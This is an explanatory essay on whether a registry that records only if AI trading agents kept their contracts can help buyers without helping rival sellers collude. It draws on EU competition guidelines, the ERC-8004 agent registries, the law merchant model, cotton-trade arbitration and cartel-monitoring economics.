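# Recording whether AI agents keep their contracts without revealing prices, capacities or plans

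## What a performance-only record contains and what it leaves out

A performance record is a log of whether the parties to contracts did what they promised. Each entry marks one commitment as honored or breached and leaves out the contract's terms. Interest in such logs has grown with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks for an owner with little supervision and can now hold a digital wallet and trade for that owner. An agent often meets a counterpart its owner has never dealt with, and it needs some reason to trust that counterpart. The proposed log records only outcomes because competing sellers can normally read any log that every buyer can read, and sellers who know each other's prices, spare capacity and plans find it easier to stop competing.

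### Why an agent wants a stranger's history

Agents already have common standards for most of a transaction. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools, Google's Agent2Agent protocol handles discovery and messages between agents, and the x402 payment standard lets an agent pay inside an ordinary web request. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two communication protocols specify how agents communicate but not whether they should trust each other. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should therefore go beyond a name or wallet address and link the operator, the software version, the tasks the agent may perform, its authority over the wallet and evidence of its past behaviour.

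Holding the payment in escrow until delivery covers part of the buyer's risk. If the seller fails to deliver, the buyer gets its money back but isn't compensated for a week its factory stood idle waiting for a part. For a small cross-border order, suing over that loss may cost more than the loss itself, so the buyer would rather know before ordering whether the seller is likely to deliver.

In an invented market, three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make the same hydraulic valve and compete for the same forty or so equipment builders. The valve makers and the builders all act through AI agents, which negotiate in private. In early February, Birch's agent agrees to deliver 5,000 valves to Dunmore, a tractor maker, by 3 March, at €42 each. The valves arrive on 12 March because Birch had sold more than its plant could make.

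The next buyer would gain a lot from the full story of that contract. It might conclude that Birch is a poor choice for a large order this spring but a good one for a small order in the autumn. Alder and Cedar would gain at least as much. They would learn what Birch charges, that its plant is full and that Dunmore is its customer. Alder could then quote Dunmore a higher price the next morning, knowing that Birch cannot undercut it. The two firms would not need to communicate for this to happen.

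### What competition authorities count as sensitive

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. It also prohibits looser "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate in practice rather than face the risks of competing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) start from the principle that each firm must decide independently how to behave on the market. Shared information can undermine that independence. A firm can use it to signal what it would like its rivals to do, and firms can reach a common understanding from the data alone, without an explicit agreement. Members of a cartel, meaning competitors who agree to fix prices, limit output or divide customers, can use it to check whether the others have kept to the deal.

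The European Commission's guidelines use the term commercially sensitive information for information whose exchange is likely to influence how competitors behave. It includes prices, costs, capacity, production, quantities, market shares, customers, and plans to enter or leave a market, along with any other important element of strategy that firms in a truly competitive market would have no incentive to reveal to each other. The exchange raises more concern when the information is detailed or lets a reader identify the firm behind a figure. A performance record cannot avoid the second concern, because it is useless to a buyer unless it identifies the firm.

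Some exchanges fall into a harsher legal class, the restriction by object. This is conduct harmful enough by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. The European Commission lists six kinds of exchange between competitors that decisions in individual cases have put in this class:

- a firm's current prices and future pricing intentions;
- its current and future production capacities;
- its current or future commercial strategy;
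- its forecasts of current and future demand;
- its forecasts of future sales;
- future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

According to the guidelines, each of these six kinds of information could remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what detail a competitor would change its conduct. None of the six is a list of past deliveries, but other information can also qualify, depending on the purpose of the exchange and the market around it. A fact about the past can also reveal something about the present. If a rival reads "Birch missed its deadline of 3 March" and takes it to mean that Birch's plant is full, the rival has learned something about Birch's current capacity.

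The guidelines also list matters that are generally harmless, including the general state of an industry, public policy, technical standards, and non-strategic information that firms need to build new business partnerships. A seller's delivery record could plausibly fall into that last category, at least where it reveals nothing about strategy.

### The minimal entry

A performance-only record of the Birch contract would need five fields.

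| Field | Entry for the Birch contract | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Seller: Birch's agent; buyer: Dunmore's agent | Attaches the outcome to firms with a name to lose |
| Contract identifier | A random number | Prevents double counting and lets the parties find the full contract |
| Due date | 3 March | Fixes the moment for judging performance |
| Outcome | Breached, by the seller | Tells the next buyer what happened |
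| Certifier | An inspection company's agent | Shows whose word the entry rests on |

The entry leaves out the price, quantity and description of the goods, the seller's capacity, the reason for any failure, the size of any refund, and offers that never became contracts. Commitments that are not yet due should also stay out of the log. If an entry appeared on the day of signing, Alder would see in February that Birch had a delivery to make in March, which would reveal part of Birch's plans. Publishing only after the outcome avoids this.

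Even these five fields can reveal too much. The entry names a customer, and "customers" is on the Commission's list. A pseudonym would hide Dunmore's name, but it would also make it harder for readers to tell a real buyer from a shell that Birch controls and uses to praise itself. The identifier could reveal the price if it is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the contract's text. Anyone who can guess the standard wording could try one price after another until the hash matched, so the designer should mix in a secret random value or use a plain random number instead.

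The outcome must also identify who failed. A supply contract holds at least two commitments, one to deliver and one to pay, so marking both parties "breached" would punish the innocent one. The certifier, called the adjudicator below, is the person, body or program that decides whether a commitment was honored. The buyer may fill this role cheaply, but then the entry is reliable only if the buyer is honest.

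The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this entry. It covers jobs that one agent does for another in return for money held in escrow. "ERC" stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, the label for application standards on Ethereum. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can change unnoticed. Each job has a number, a client, a provider, an evaluator who alone may declare submitted work complete, an expiry time and a status. The client and provider correspond to the parties, the evaluator to the certifier, the expiry time to the due date, and the status to the outcome. A performance-only record would have to leave out two other fields, the free-text job description and the budget, which is the price.

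Deleting the budget field would not hide the price, because the program in Crapis and colleagues' design also announces the amount publicly when the parties set the budget and again when the escrow pays out. Even if a performance record omits the price, readers can easily find it when the payment system beside the record is public. The payments would also have to be private, or run elsewhere.

The draft's final states also show that deciding whether a contract was "breached" takes judgment. A job can end as completed, rejected or expired. Completion counts in the provider's favour. Rejection may count against the provider or be neutral, depending on who rejected the job and why, because a client can also end a job this way before paying anything in. Expiry may be the provider's fault for not submitting work or the client's for not evaluating it. A yes-or-no record needs a rule for each of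 these cases.

### Whose promises, and who reads about them

The Birch contract is a supply contract, made between a buyer and a seller. An agreement between competitors is made between firms that sell, or buy, in the same market, such as a promise by Alder and Cedar to stay away from each other's customers. The law treats the two differently. Birch and Dunmore cannot do business without telling each other the price and the quantity. The European Commission notes that information exchanges between a supplier and a buyer may benefit from a block exemption, a regulation that clears a whole category of agreements in advance. To qualify, the information must relate directly to carrying out their contract and be necessary to improve the production or distribution of the goods. Dunmore may even show Birch's quote to Alder to bargain for a lower one, so long as it acts independently and is not passing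 messages for a cartel.

The position changes when the same facts pass from Birch to Alder through a permanent channel. An exchange through a third party can count as an exchange between competitors, and the guidelines mention platforms, trade organisations, customers and shared algorithms as possible intermediaries. A shared registry of contract outcomes could be another. Its operator cannot rely on every contract in it being an ordinary sale, because the concern is what the sellers learn about each other by reading it.

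Leaving out the terms also makes it hard to tell what kind of contract an entry records. If Alder and Cedar logged their promise about customers as "contract 8812, honored", the entry would look like any other. A registry meant for supply contracts therefore needs some check, when the parties open an entry, that one of them is selling to the other.

It also matters who benefits from reading the information. Petrol stations put their prices on large signs that both drivers and rival stations can see. The European Commission considers this good for consumers in the absence of collusion, since drivers can compare prices before they fill up. It is more suspicious of announcements about future pricing intentions, which don't commit the firm to anything towards its customers but may reveal a lot to competitors. A performance record resembles the petrol sign in that buyers have an evident use for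 it, but the resemblance weakens if buyers could get the same protection from a record that rivals cannot open.

### ERC-8004, a public record in use

The best-known public record for agents is ERC-8004. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find and choose one another without already trusting each other. It has three registries, each a program on a blockchain. Longer documents are kept in files elsewhere.

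The Identity Registry gives each agent a number in the form of a transferable token. The token points to a registration file, normally held off the chain, that contains the agent's name, a description, its web addresses and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* standard expressly allows the description to include pricing. The registry does not establish who is behind the number. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) calls the number a protocol identity and contrasts it with an economic identity, and only the protocol identity exists on the chain. If Birch could abandon a bad record by registering a new agent, the "parties" field in the minimal entry would be of little use.

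The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. According to Xiong and colleagues, the deployed version stores a number, its decimal places, two free-form tags that name what the number measures, and a mark if the client has withdrawn the feedback. The program writes the web address of the rated service, the location of a longer feedback file and that file's fingerprint to the chain's public log instead of its own storage, and anyone can collect them there. The linked file must identify the agent, the client, the time and the value. It may also include the task and a proof of payment, which can contain the transaction's reference on the chain. On a public chain, anyone can generally use that reference to find the amount paid.

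Through the Validation Registry, an agent asks an independent validator to check its work. The validator might repeat the computation with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof. In the version Ethereum published, the chain stores the validator's address, the agent's number, a fingerprint of the request, a tag, the time of the last update and a result from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failed and 100 passed. The inputs and outputs the validator needs stay in a linked file. Of the three registries, this one is closest to the minimal entry because a third party certifies a result and the details are stored elsewhere, but nothing in the design makes the linked file confidential.

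The standard has moved towards putting more on the chain. In the first draft, by De Rossi and colleagues, the blockchain recorded only that a client had permission to rate an agent, and the client kept the rating in its own file. The later text put a score from 0 to 100 on the chain. The deployed contracts accept any positive or negative number, and the client uses tags to say what it means. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, which describes the tags, lists success rate and response time, but also cumulative revenues and trading yield. A performance-only record would leave out figures such as an agent's revenue. Here they stay on the chain, because a client can mark its feedback as withdrawn but cannot delete it.

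The Identity and Reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base within days. By 13 May those three chains had about 173,000 registered agents, though Xiong and colleagues found that most of the registrations were placeholders. They found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main networks in that period. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* also lists only the Identity and Reputation registries as live contracts. A software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.1*, has settings for 16 main networks and 14 test networks, so the reach is wider than three chains. The library also includes code for validation, but that does not show that anyone runs it.

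The standard's formal status is a little less certain. QuickNode, a vendor, says on its *ERC-8004 Explorer* page that the standard became final in early 2026. That is consistent with *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a standard for verifying agents that is marked final and requires ERC-8004.

If Alder, Birch and Cedar used ERC-8004 today, Dunmore could post a score of zero against Birch's agent with a tag such as "delivery". Dunmore would not have to give a due date or a contract number, and it could include the price. Alder and Cedar could read the whole entry. One could build the minimal entry on these registries, but only with extra rules about what clients may write.

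### Four positions

Supporters of a performance-only record hold that a list of honored and breached commitments gives buyers what they need while hiding from rivals the prices, capacities and plans that make collusion easy. Critics reply that cartels struggle to detect members who cheat, and that a trusted log of kept promises would solve that problem even without prices. Others think the record contains too little, because a yes-or-no score treats a nine-day delay the same as fraud and tempts firms to game it. They would add reasons, sizes and context. A fourth group cares more about who can read the record than about what it contains. They would let a buyer check a seller's record through an independent trustee or a cryptographic proof, but keep it from the seller's competitors.

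## The case for recording only whether promises were kept

A seller that breaks a contract may lose the profit on later sales if other buyers find out and stay away. For a seller that expects to keep trading, this possible loss deters breaches much as a deposit would. Supporters of a performance-only record argue that the deterrent requires very little information, because later buyers need to know that the seller broke its word but not what price it charged.

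### How much future trade it takes

Suppose Birch's plant could in fact make Dunmore's valves on time. A week before delivery, another builder offers €48 each for the same 5,000 valves, €6 more than Dunmore agreed to pay. Birch would gain €30,000 by diverting the batch. This would be a strategic default, a breach that a firm chooses because it pays better than keeping the contract, and a record can deter this kind of breach.

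Call the gain from breach g. Let v be the profit per period that Birch would lose if buyers stopped dealing with it, say €5,000 a month. Next month's profit is worth a little less to Birch than today's, partly because of interest and partly because Birch may have left the market by then. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this: a euro next month is worth δ euros now, a euro in two months δ² euros, and so on. If buyers turn away for good, Birch loses

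δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ).

Birch therefore honors the contract if g ≤ δv/(1−δ).

In thousands of euros, g is 30 and v is 5. With δ = 0.9 the lost trade is worth 45, more than g, so Birch delivers to Dunmore. With δ = 0.8 it is worth 20, less than g, so Birch diverts the valves. Birch's choice changes at δ = g/(g+v), or about 0.857. A monthly factor of 0.9 is low for a settled business. At an interest rate of one percent a month and with no risk of closing, δ would be about 0.99 and the lost trade would be worth 495. The main concern is firms that trade rarely or expect to disappear soon.

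The price matters here because it helps determine g. But Birch and Dunmore already know the price, and the condition doesn't require Alder, Cedar or the next buyer to know it.

### The law merchant model, step by step

The condition assumes that later buyers hear about the breach and act on it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) works out what this would require among strangers. It studies medieval Europe, where private judges settled merchants' disputes under a body of trading custom known as the law merchant. The judges could rule against a merchant from a distant town but had little power to make him pay, so it is puzzling that merchants used them at all.

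In the model, two traders meet in a prisoner's dilemma, where each either deals honestly or cheats. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, both get nothing. In a single meeting, each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating.

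If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, judges are unnecessary. A trader who cheats one partner can expect the next one to punish him, even if he never meets his victim again. Milgrom and colleagues prove that honesty can last in such a community when δ is at least as large as both β/(1+β) and (α−1)/(1+β). At the other extreme they consider, no two traders ever meet twice and no news of a trader's conduct can reach his later partners, so everyone cheats at every opportunity.

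Long-distance trade was closer to the second case, and so is a market of AI agents that have never dealt with each other. The judge fills the gap. Each round of trade now has six steps:

1. **Query.** Before trading, either party may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. **Trade.** The two deal honestly or cheat.
3. **Complaint.** Either party may complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he made a query in step 1.
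4. **Judgment.** If the complainant was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards him damages, J.
5. **Payment.** The cheat may pay or refuse. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J because moving wealth over long distances can be expensive. Refusing costs him nothing that day.
6. **Record.** If he refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

The traders' strategy is to query, deal honestly with anyone who has a clean record, complain if cheated, and pay any judgment against them. If either party skipped the query or has an unpaid judgment, both cheat, which Milgrom and colleagues interpret as a refusal to trade.

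To see whether anyone would gain by departing from this, start with the last choice. A cheat who pays the judgment can go on trading and earn 1−Q per round, so he pays as long as f(J) is no more than δ(1−Q)/(1−δ). Knowing this, the victim complains if the damages at least cover the cost of complaining, J ≥ C. And knowing that, a trader deals honestly in the first place if cheating would cost him at least what it brings in, f(J) ≥ α−1. Some amount of damages satisfies all three conditions exactly when

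δ(1−Q)/(1−δ) ≥ the larger of α−1 and f(C).

The left side is Birch's lost trade, with v = 1−Q. The gain from breach is g = α−1. The model also requires complaining to be cheap enough for victims to do it. Otherwise, the judge never hears about the cheating and the record stays empty, however much trade is at stake.

The system can work under quite bad conditions. In one example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest dealing, the query consumes a third of an honest trader's profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages vanish on the way to the victim. Honesty still holds at δ = 0.9, though with nothing to spare: the future trade is worth 6 and the gain from cheating is also 6. (The paper's table gives the judgment itself as 6. The inequality holds only if 6 is the loser's total cost, of which 3 reaches the victim.)

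The query requirement gives each trader a reason to check his partner's record. Checking mostly benefits other people, because it makes cheating less profitable for everyone's partners, so a trader might be tempted to skip it and save the fee. Under the requirement, a trader who skips the query loses the right to complain, so his partner cheats him. An agent registry could copy this by accepting complaints only from agents that looked up their counterpart before signing. The registry would then hold a log of who was about to trade with whom, which competitors should not be able to read.

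### What the judge knows and what later traders learn

The model separates the judge's knowledge from the record's contents at every step.

| Event | What the judge learns | What a later trader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Query | That two traders are about to deal | Nothing |
| Complaint | Enough about the deal to decide who cheated | Nothing |
| Judgment, then payment | The amount of the damages | Nothing |
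| Judgment, then refusal | That the loser has not paid | That he has an unpaid judgment |

The record includes neither prices nor the amount of damages. As Milgrom and colleagues point out, the judge only has to communicate whether there are any outstanding judgments. This also makes it easier for a trader to check a partner, because he can go to one place instead of finding and questioning each of that partner's earlier partners.

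The record contains even less than the five-field entry for the Birch contract. It omits due dates, honored contracts, and any cheating for which the trader paid damages. If Birch delivered late and compensated Dunmore, the judge would still report Birch as a trader in good standing. A log that includes honored commitments reveals more, because a reader can count how many contracts each seller completes.

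The model shows that traders can keep each other honest without publishing prices. It cannot show whether even a record of only kept and broken promises would help sellers collude, because its traders have no competitors and a trader's earnings from honest dealing do not depend on what anyone else knows about him.

The story may not fit medieval history. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, where the authorities admitted only merchants in good standing. Two economic historians, Edwards and Ogilvie, re-examined the fairs in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* and concluded that public institutions, rather than a private system, enforced contracts there. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a favourable review on the law and economics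 blog Truth on the Market, also mentions research questioning whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. These objections do not affect the mathematics, but they make the fairs weak evidence that a record can replace courts. A modern market that has used such a record would be a better test.

### How cotton traders treat unpaid awards

Cotton merchants have run their own system of contract law since the mid-1800s. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, the legal scholar Bernstein (2001) studied the American part of this system through arbitration files and interviews. She found that merchants and textile mills had almost entirely left the public courts, instead taking their disputes to tribunals of experienced traders and promptly complying with the rulings.

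Neither of the two main tribunals required a trader to reveal its profit margins, stocks or other customers to collect damages. The usual award was the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus a small penalty. Under the rules of the Board of Appeals, which heard disputes between merchants and mills, the market price came from three outside offers. The Board decided on written evidence with the parties' names blacked out, and sent its opinions, also without names, to all members of both trade associations. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose tribunal mostly handled disputes between merchants, named the parties in its opinions but did not make the opinions public.

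Under one Memphis rule, a buyer whose cotton arrives late can collect 10 cents per bale per day without proving any loss, or claim up to 25 cents if it proves that the delay cost more. A buyer can therefore keep its business private by accepting a smaller award.

If a merchant ignored an award, its association could expel it and publicize the expulsion widely. According to Bernstein, this was usually enough to make merchants pay unless they were bankrupt or close to it. The Memphis exchange could also auction a merchant's seat to pay an award, but a seat was worth only about $2,500 by the late 1990s. The greater threat was losing business, because membership strongly affected a merchant's domestic profits and was essential for international trade. Some merchants even repaid debts that a bankruptcy court had cancelled, since other members would otherwise block their return.

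Few disputes got as far as a ruling. The Memphis tribunal issued 92 decisions from 1944 to 1991, about two a year, though members of its exchange typically handled about three quarters of the American cotton trade. This fits the law merchant model, in which the threat of a complaint prevents cheating, so nobody has to complain. But traders may also have settled most of their disputes privately, and the figures can't be used to separate the two explanations.

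In important American disputes, the parties' names soon spread through gossip, even when the Board had removed them. Bernstein suggests that this suited insiders, who heard about a firm in trouble before railroads and insurers did. Mills did not face expulsion, but merchants often refused to sell to a mill that ignored an award, or would sell only at a high price or for cash in advance. Traders thus knew much more than the official record contained. Anonymous agents have no such gossip, so they would have to rely more on the record.

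International cotton trade has a more formal version. The International Cotton Association (2026), a trade body that arbitrates under English law, sets out the procedure in its current rule book:

- The winner of an arbitration reports in writing that the loser has not complied with the award.
- The association's staff write to the loser, who has 14 days to give compelling reasons against a listing.
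- The directors consider the reply and may then publish the firm's name "and appropriate details" on the public part of the association's website.
- If the firm settles, the winner must tell the association immediately so that it can remove the name.

The bylaw does not specify which details are appropriate, but it does not require the contract price. The association's preface to the rules describes its arbitration as "No Fault". The aim is to put both parties where they would have been if they had carried out the contract, without blaming either. The list works much like the judge's record in the 1990 model, because a firm can fail to perform and still stay off the list if it pays what the arbitrators award.

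The boycott is stricter than in the model, because it doesn't rely on each trader's self-interest. A member that makes a new contract with a listed firm faces an investigation and possible disciplinary action. A member may continue an existing contract if it sends the directors a copy within seven days. It may black out confidential information, but the copy must show the contract's date, reference number and expected completion date. These three facts closely match the identifier and due date in the minimal entry. But the member must also report every six months how much cotton it has delivered and how much is outstanding. Enforcing the boycott therefore takes more information than the public list contains, and that information goes to directors who come largely from the trade itself.

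The May update of the International Cotton Association's *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2026) had 654 firms in its first part, including firms that related cotton associations had reported. The association had added 21 firms and removed 16 since the start of the year. At that rate most defaulters stay listed for a long time, so the list evidently does not make all of them pay. It is harder to judge whether the list deters other firms from defaulting, because it does not show how many lost an arbitration and paid to stay off it.

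### Why a fuller record may deter less

Giving buyers extra information can weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much trade a seller loses after a breach, and the information can reduce that loss.

Suppose the record also contained favourable facts about Birch, such as a new plant, large stocks and years of fast deliveries. Some buyers would then keep ordering even after Birch broke its promise to Dunmore. If Birch kept €2,000 of its €5,000 monthly profit, only €3,000 would be at stake. At δ = 0.9 the loss would be worth €27,000, less than the €30,000 that Birch gains by diverting the valves. Under the bare record, buyers would see little besides the breach and would be more likely to stop ordering, so Birch would deliver.

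The argument depends on buyers taking an unexplained "breached" seriously. If they learned to ignore it because the breach could have had any cause, v would fall and the advantage would disappear. But if they do take it seriously, a seller whose factory flooded would lose as much trade as one that sold the goods elsewhere, and buyers would lose a supplier they might have been happy with. Even an expert inspection doesn't always show whether a breach was deliberate. Bernstein notes that when a cotton inspector finds that a shipment does not match the contract, this does not reveal whether the seller sent the wrong goods on purpose.

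### Lasting identity

All of this assumes that the firm with the bad record suffers from it, which has not always been true in the cotton trade. In 2014 the president of the International Cotton Association, Mohit Shah, complained that listed firms had for some time been trading through "phoenix companies", new firms set up to get around the list. The association had a team to trace such links, and from June 2014 it barred members from dealing with the linked firms too. Linked firms now form the second part of the list. Under the 2026 rules, the directors must have evidence of a close relationship or a "Common Controlling Mind" before they list a linked firm. The firm can object beforehand and appeal afterwards.

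Software agents make the problem worse, since registering a new agent is much easier than founding a cotton company.

A common remedy is for buyers to withhold business from newcomers. In the Birch example, a firm with a new name would have to forgo the €5,000 monthly profit for 11 months before starting over cost more than the €30,000 gain. At δ = 0.9, 11 months of lost profit are worth about €30,900, while ten months are worth only €29,300. Honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. The best reason to record kept promises, which the medieval judge did not need to do, is that a firm with a new name starts with no breaches on its record but cannot show a history of kept promises. This protection works only if the history stays with the firm that earned it. Because ERC-8004 identities are transferable, a cheat might buy a good history from someone else.

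### Truthful entries

Deterrence weakens in proportion to the share of breaches missing from the record. If buyers hear about only 60% of breaches, Birch's expected loss from diverting the valves is 60% of 45, or 27, and it takes the better offer. At least two thirds of breaches must reach the record to deter Birch.

Even a small rate of false breach entries can make an otherwise honest firm cheat. Suppose that in any month an honest seller has a 5% chance of ending up with a false breach on its record and losing all later trade. It then has less reason to protect its good name, because it may lose it anyway. This risk effectively lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which reduces the trade at stake from 45 to about 29.5. That is just below Birch's gain from breach, so Birch would do better to cheat.

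For most of their paper, Milgrom and colleagues assume that the judge is honest and never makes a mistake. They also consider a judge who demands bribes from honest traders by threatening to report false unpaid judgments against them. A trader expects that paying once would lead to more demands, so he refuses and sits out the round, and the judge earns no fee. Refusal remains the better choice if α−1 ≤ (1−Q)(2δ−1)/(1−δ). In the Birch example, this lowers the largest gain that the system can deter from 45 to 40, which still covers the 30. They think it is harder to stop a cheat from paying the judge to hide a real judgment, since both profit from the lie, and they leave that problem open.

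The cotton association holds the party that reports an unpaid award responsible for the accuracy of the report, and that party must cover the association's losses if the information is wrong. This responsibility covers only the report of non-payment. The arbitrators, who would have seen the contract, decide whether anyone owed the money.

### Comparable commitments

In the 1990 model, every trade has the same stakes, so a clean record means the same thing for every partner, but the stakes of real contracts vary. If Birch has honored fifty small orders, each of which it could have broken for a gain of €10,000 or less, its record shows that gains of that size did not tempt it. It would have the same record if it were planning to break the first contract that it could gain €60,000 by breaking. Birch would break that contract, because it would lose only €45,000 of future trade by doing so.

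A buyer can partly correct for this without seeing anyone else's prices. It knows the size of its own order and can estimate how much a seller might gain by breaking the contract. If that gain is far more than the seller's ordinary business seems to justify, the buyer can use escrow or split the order into smaller deliveries. But ordinary business is hard to judge from entries that leave out quantities and values, because fifty honored contracts could cover fifty valves or fifty thousand.

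Commitments must also share a standard for what counts as keeping them. Cotton traders achieve this with unusually rigid rules. The American trade rules that Bernstein studied mostly avoid flexible words such as "reasonable", and arbitrators applied the written terms even when they thought the outcome unfair. The International Cotton Association defines "prompt" as within 14 days and "immediately" as within three. With such definitions, "breached" means roughly the same in one contract as in the next. A registry for agents that sell everything from hydraulic valves to computing time would need similar definitions for each trade before buyers could safely compare the entries.

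## The case that a compliance record is what a cartel needs

The members of a cartel have much the same problem as the merchants in the 1990 model. Each has made a promise that no court will enforce, and each could earn more by breaking it. The members know the price because they agreed on it, but they often don't know who has kept to it. Critics of the performance-only record therefore think that leaving out prices doesn't address the danger.

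### How a cartel notices cheating

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumes that the sellers in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, want to collude. He argues that they often fail because they have trouble policing their agreement. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) calls the theory a central pillar of merger policy in most of the world's antitrust systems.

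A cartel member that secretly undercuts the agreed price wins extra customers while the others keep to it. Once the others find out, they match the cut and the advantage disappears. If they find out slowly, or only some of the time, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that cheating brings in little. A cartel that can better monitor whether members have kept to the agreement can therefore charge more.

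Cartel members can't find out who is cheating just by asking. A cheat will deny the discount, blame a disobedient subordinate, or hide the discount in some other term of the sale. When a buyer mentions a low offer, the seller withdraws it, so buyers learn to keep quiet. Buyers also invent offers to see how rival sellers react. Stigler thinks even inspecting the sellers' accounts gives only limited assurance. That leaves circumstantial evidence, mainly that one firm is losing customers and another is gaining them.

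*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die would give a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. The chance falls to about 2% for 40 losses out of 100, and to practically zero for 400 out of 1,000. A firm that watches its own sales has to make the same judgment, often with too few customers to be sure.

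The valve market shows how much cheating this allows. Stigler's model treats all buyers as equal in size. Suppose each of the 40 equipment builders has a 90% chance of staying with its regular supplier in a given round of orders. Alder has about 13 regular customers and normally loses 1.3 of them. In Stigler's rule of thumb, a firm suspects cheating when its losses are one standard deviation above average and a single rival has picked up one standard deviation more than its usual share of them. Alder would therefore tolerate losing 2.4 customers, up to two of them to Birch. Birch would have gained 0.7 customers from Alder without any price cuts, so it can take about 1.3 extra. If it takes the same number from Cedar, it raises its sales by about 20% before either firm has grounds to accuse it.

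Two kinds of agreement are easier to police. Stigler considers fixed market shares probably the most efficient, if someone inspects each member's output and members compensate one another for deviations. Assigning each buyer to a single seller is almost as good. In both cases a member makes a promise about its own conduct, and an inspector can record whether the member kept it without reporting any prices.

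### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what a cartel can do if it has no inspector. In their model, the members see the market price but can see neither one another's output nor the state of demand. A low price may mean that somebody has overproduced or that buyers simply want less. The members agree on a trigger price and follow three rules:

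1. While the market price stays above the trigger, each member produces only its restricted share.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, every member produces what suits it best given the others' output, for a fixed number of periods. This is a price war.
3. After the war, they all return to their restricted shares.

In equilibrium no member of the cartel cheats, and every member knows this. They fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable without the threat of one. Weak demand therefore causes every price war in the model.

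These false alarms are expensive. Suppose a member earns 10 per period from colluding and 4 during a price war, and discounts the future by δ = 0.9 per period. A war lasts five periods, and in each normal period there is a 10% chance that weak demand will start one. Green and Porter's formula for the value of membership then becomes

V = 4/(1−δ) + (10−4)/(1−δ + 0.1(δ−δ⁶)),

which is about 84. Colluding without interruption would be worth 100, and never colluding would be worth 40. The false alarms thus use up 16 of the 60 that collusion could add. They may not even deter cheating. If a cheat can gain 8 in one period, the threat works only if cheating raises the chance of a price war from 10% to about 60%.

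An accurate record of who kept to the output limits would save the members these losses. Green and Porter had to assume that firms lack such information to get their result. They say their model does not suit an industry whose transactions are few and publicly announced, or one in which firms have completely accurate and current figures on market shares. In such an industry, if keeping to the agreement pays, price wars never happen.

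The firms in the model also have no way to punish one member alone. If a log showed that Birch had deviated, Alder and Cedar could offer low prices to Birch's customers without cutting prices in the rest of the market. The European Commission likewise says in its guidelines that information about individual firms makes it easier to single out the one that deviated, and that firms can use past as well as present data to decide when to retaliate and against whom.

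Removing the names would not reliably solve this. According to the Commission, members of a very tight and stable oligopoly may only need to know that "someone" has deviated, since they can then retaliate across the whole market. In a market of three firms, if Alder knows it didn't cheat, it has only two suspects.

Perfect monitoring would also make a cartel harder for outsiders to detect. Green and Porter point out that alternating spells of high prices and price wars make it possible to identify collusion from market data. A cartel with perfect monitoring would show only steady high prices, which are harder to distinguish from those in an ordinary market with high costs.

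### How quickly a breach comes to light

Suppose now that the members always catch a cheat, but only after k periods. A member earns 10 per period while the cartel holds. A cheat earns 18 per period for those k periods and 4 per period from then on.

Colluding forever is worth 10/(1−δ). Cheating is worth

[18(1−δᵏ) + 4δᵏ]/(1−δ).

Colluding is at least as good if 10 ≥ 18 − 14δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 8/14.

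| Periods until detection (k) | Smallest δ at which collusion lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.95 |

With a monthly δ of 0.9, the value used for Birch earlier, the cartel survives if cheating is detected within five months but collapses if detection takes six. With δ = 0.99, more typical of a settled business, the cartel would hold even if detection took four and a half years. Fast detection therefore matters most for firms that expect to leave the market soon, or that can take a lot of business before anyone notices. For patient firms, a reliable record helps mainly by preventing price wars over false alarms.

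AI agents could make k very small. The European Commission warns that algorithms can detect price deviations in real time and make punishment more effective. If the log were public, Alder's agent could check it every few minutes and undercut Birch as soon as Birch was marked "breached". A program on a shared ledger could do this automatically, so Birch would know in advance that punishment was certain.

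The registry could publish its entries after a delay. The Commission considers old information generally less useful for detecting deviations in time to punish them, and in past cases it has treated firm-level data more than a year old as historical. It does not apply this as a fixed rule, and in a case involving Sony, the EU's General Court considered past auction results highly relevant for monitoring competitors.

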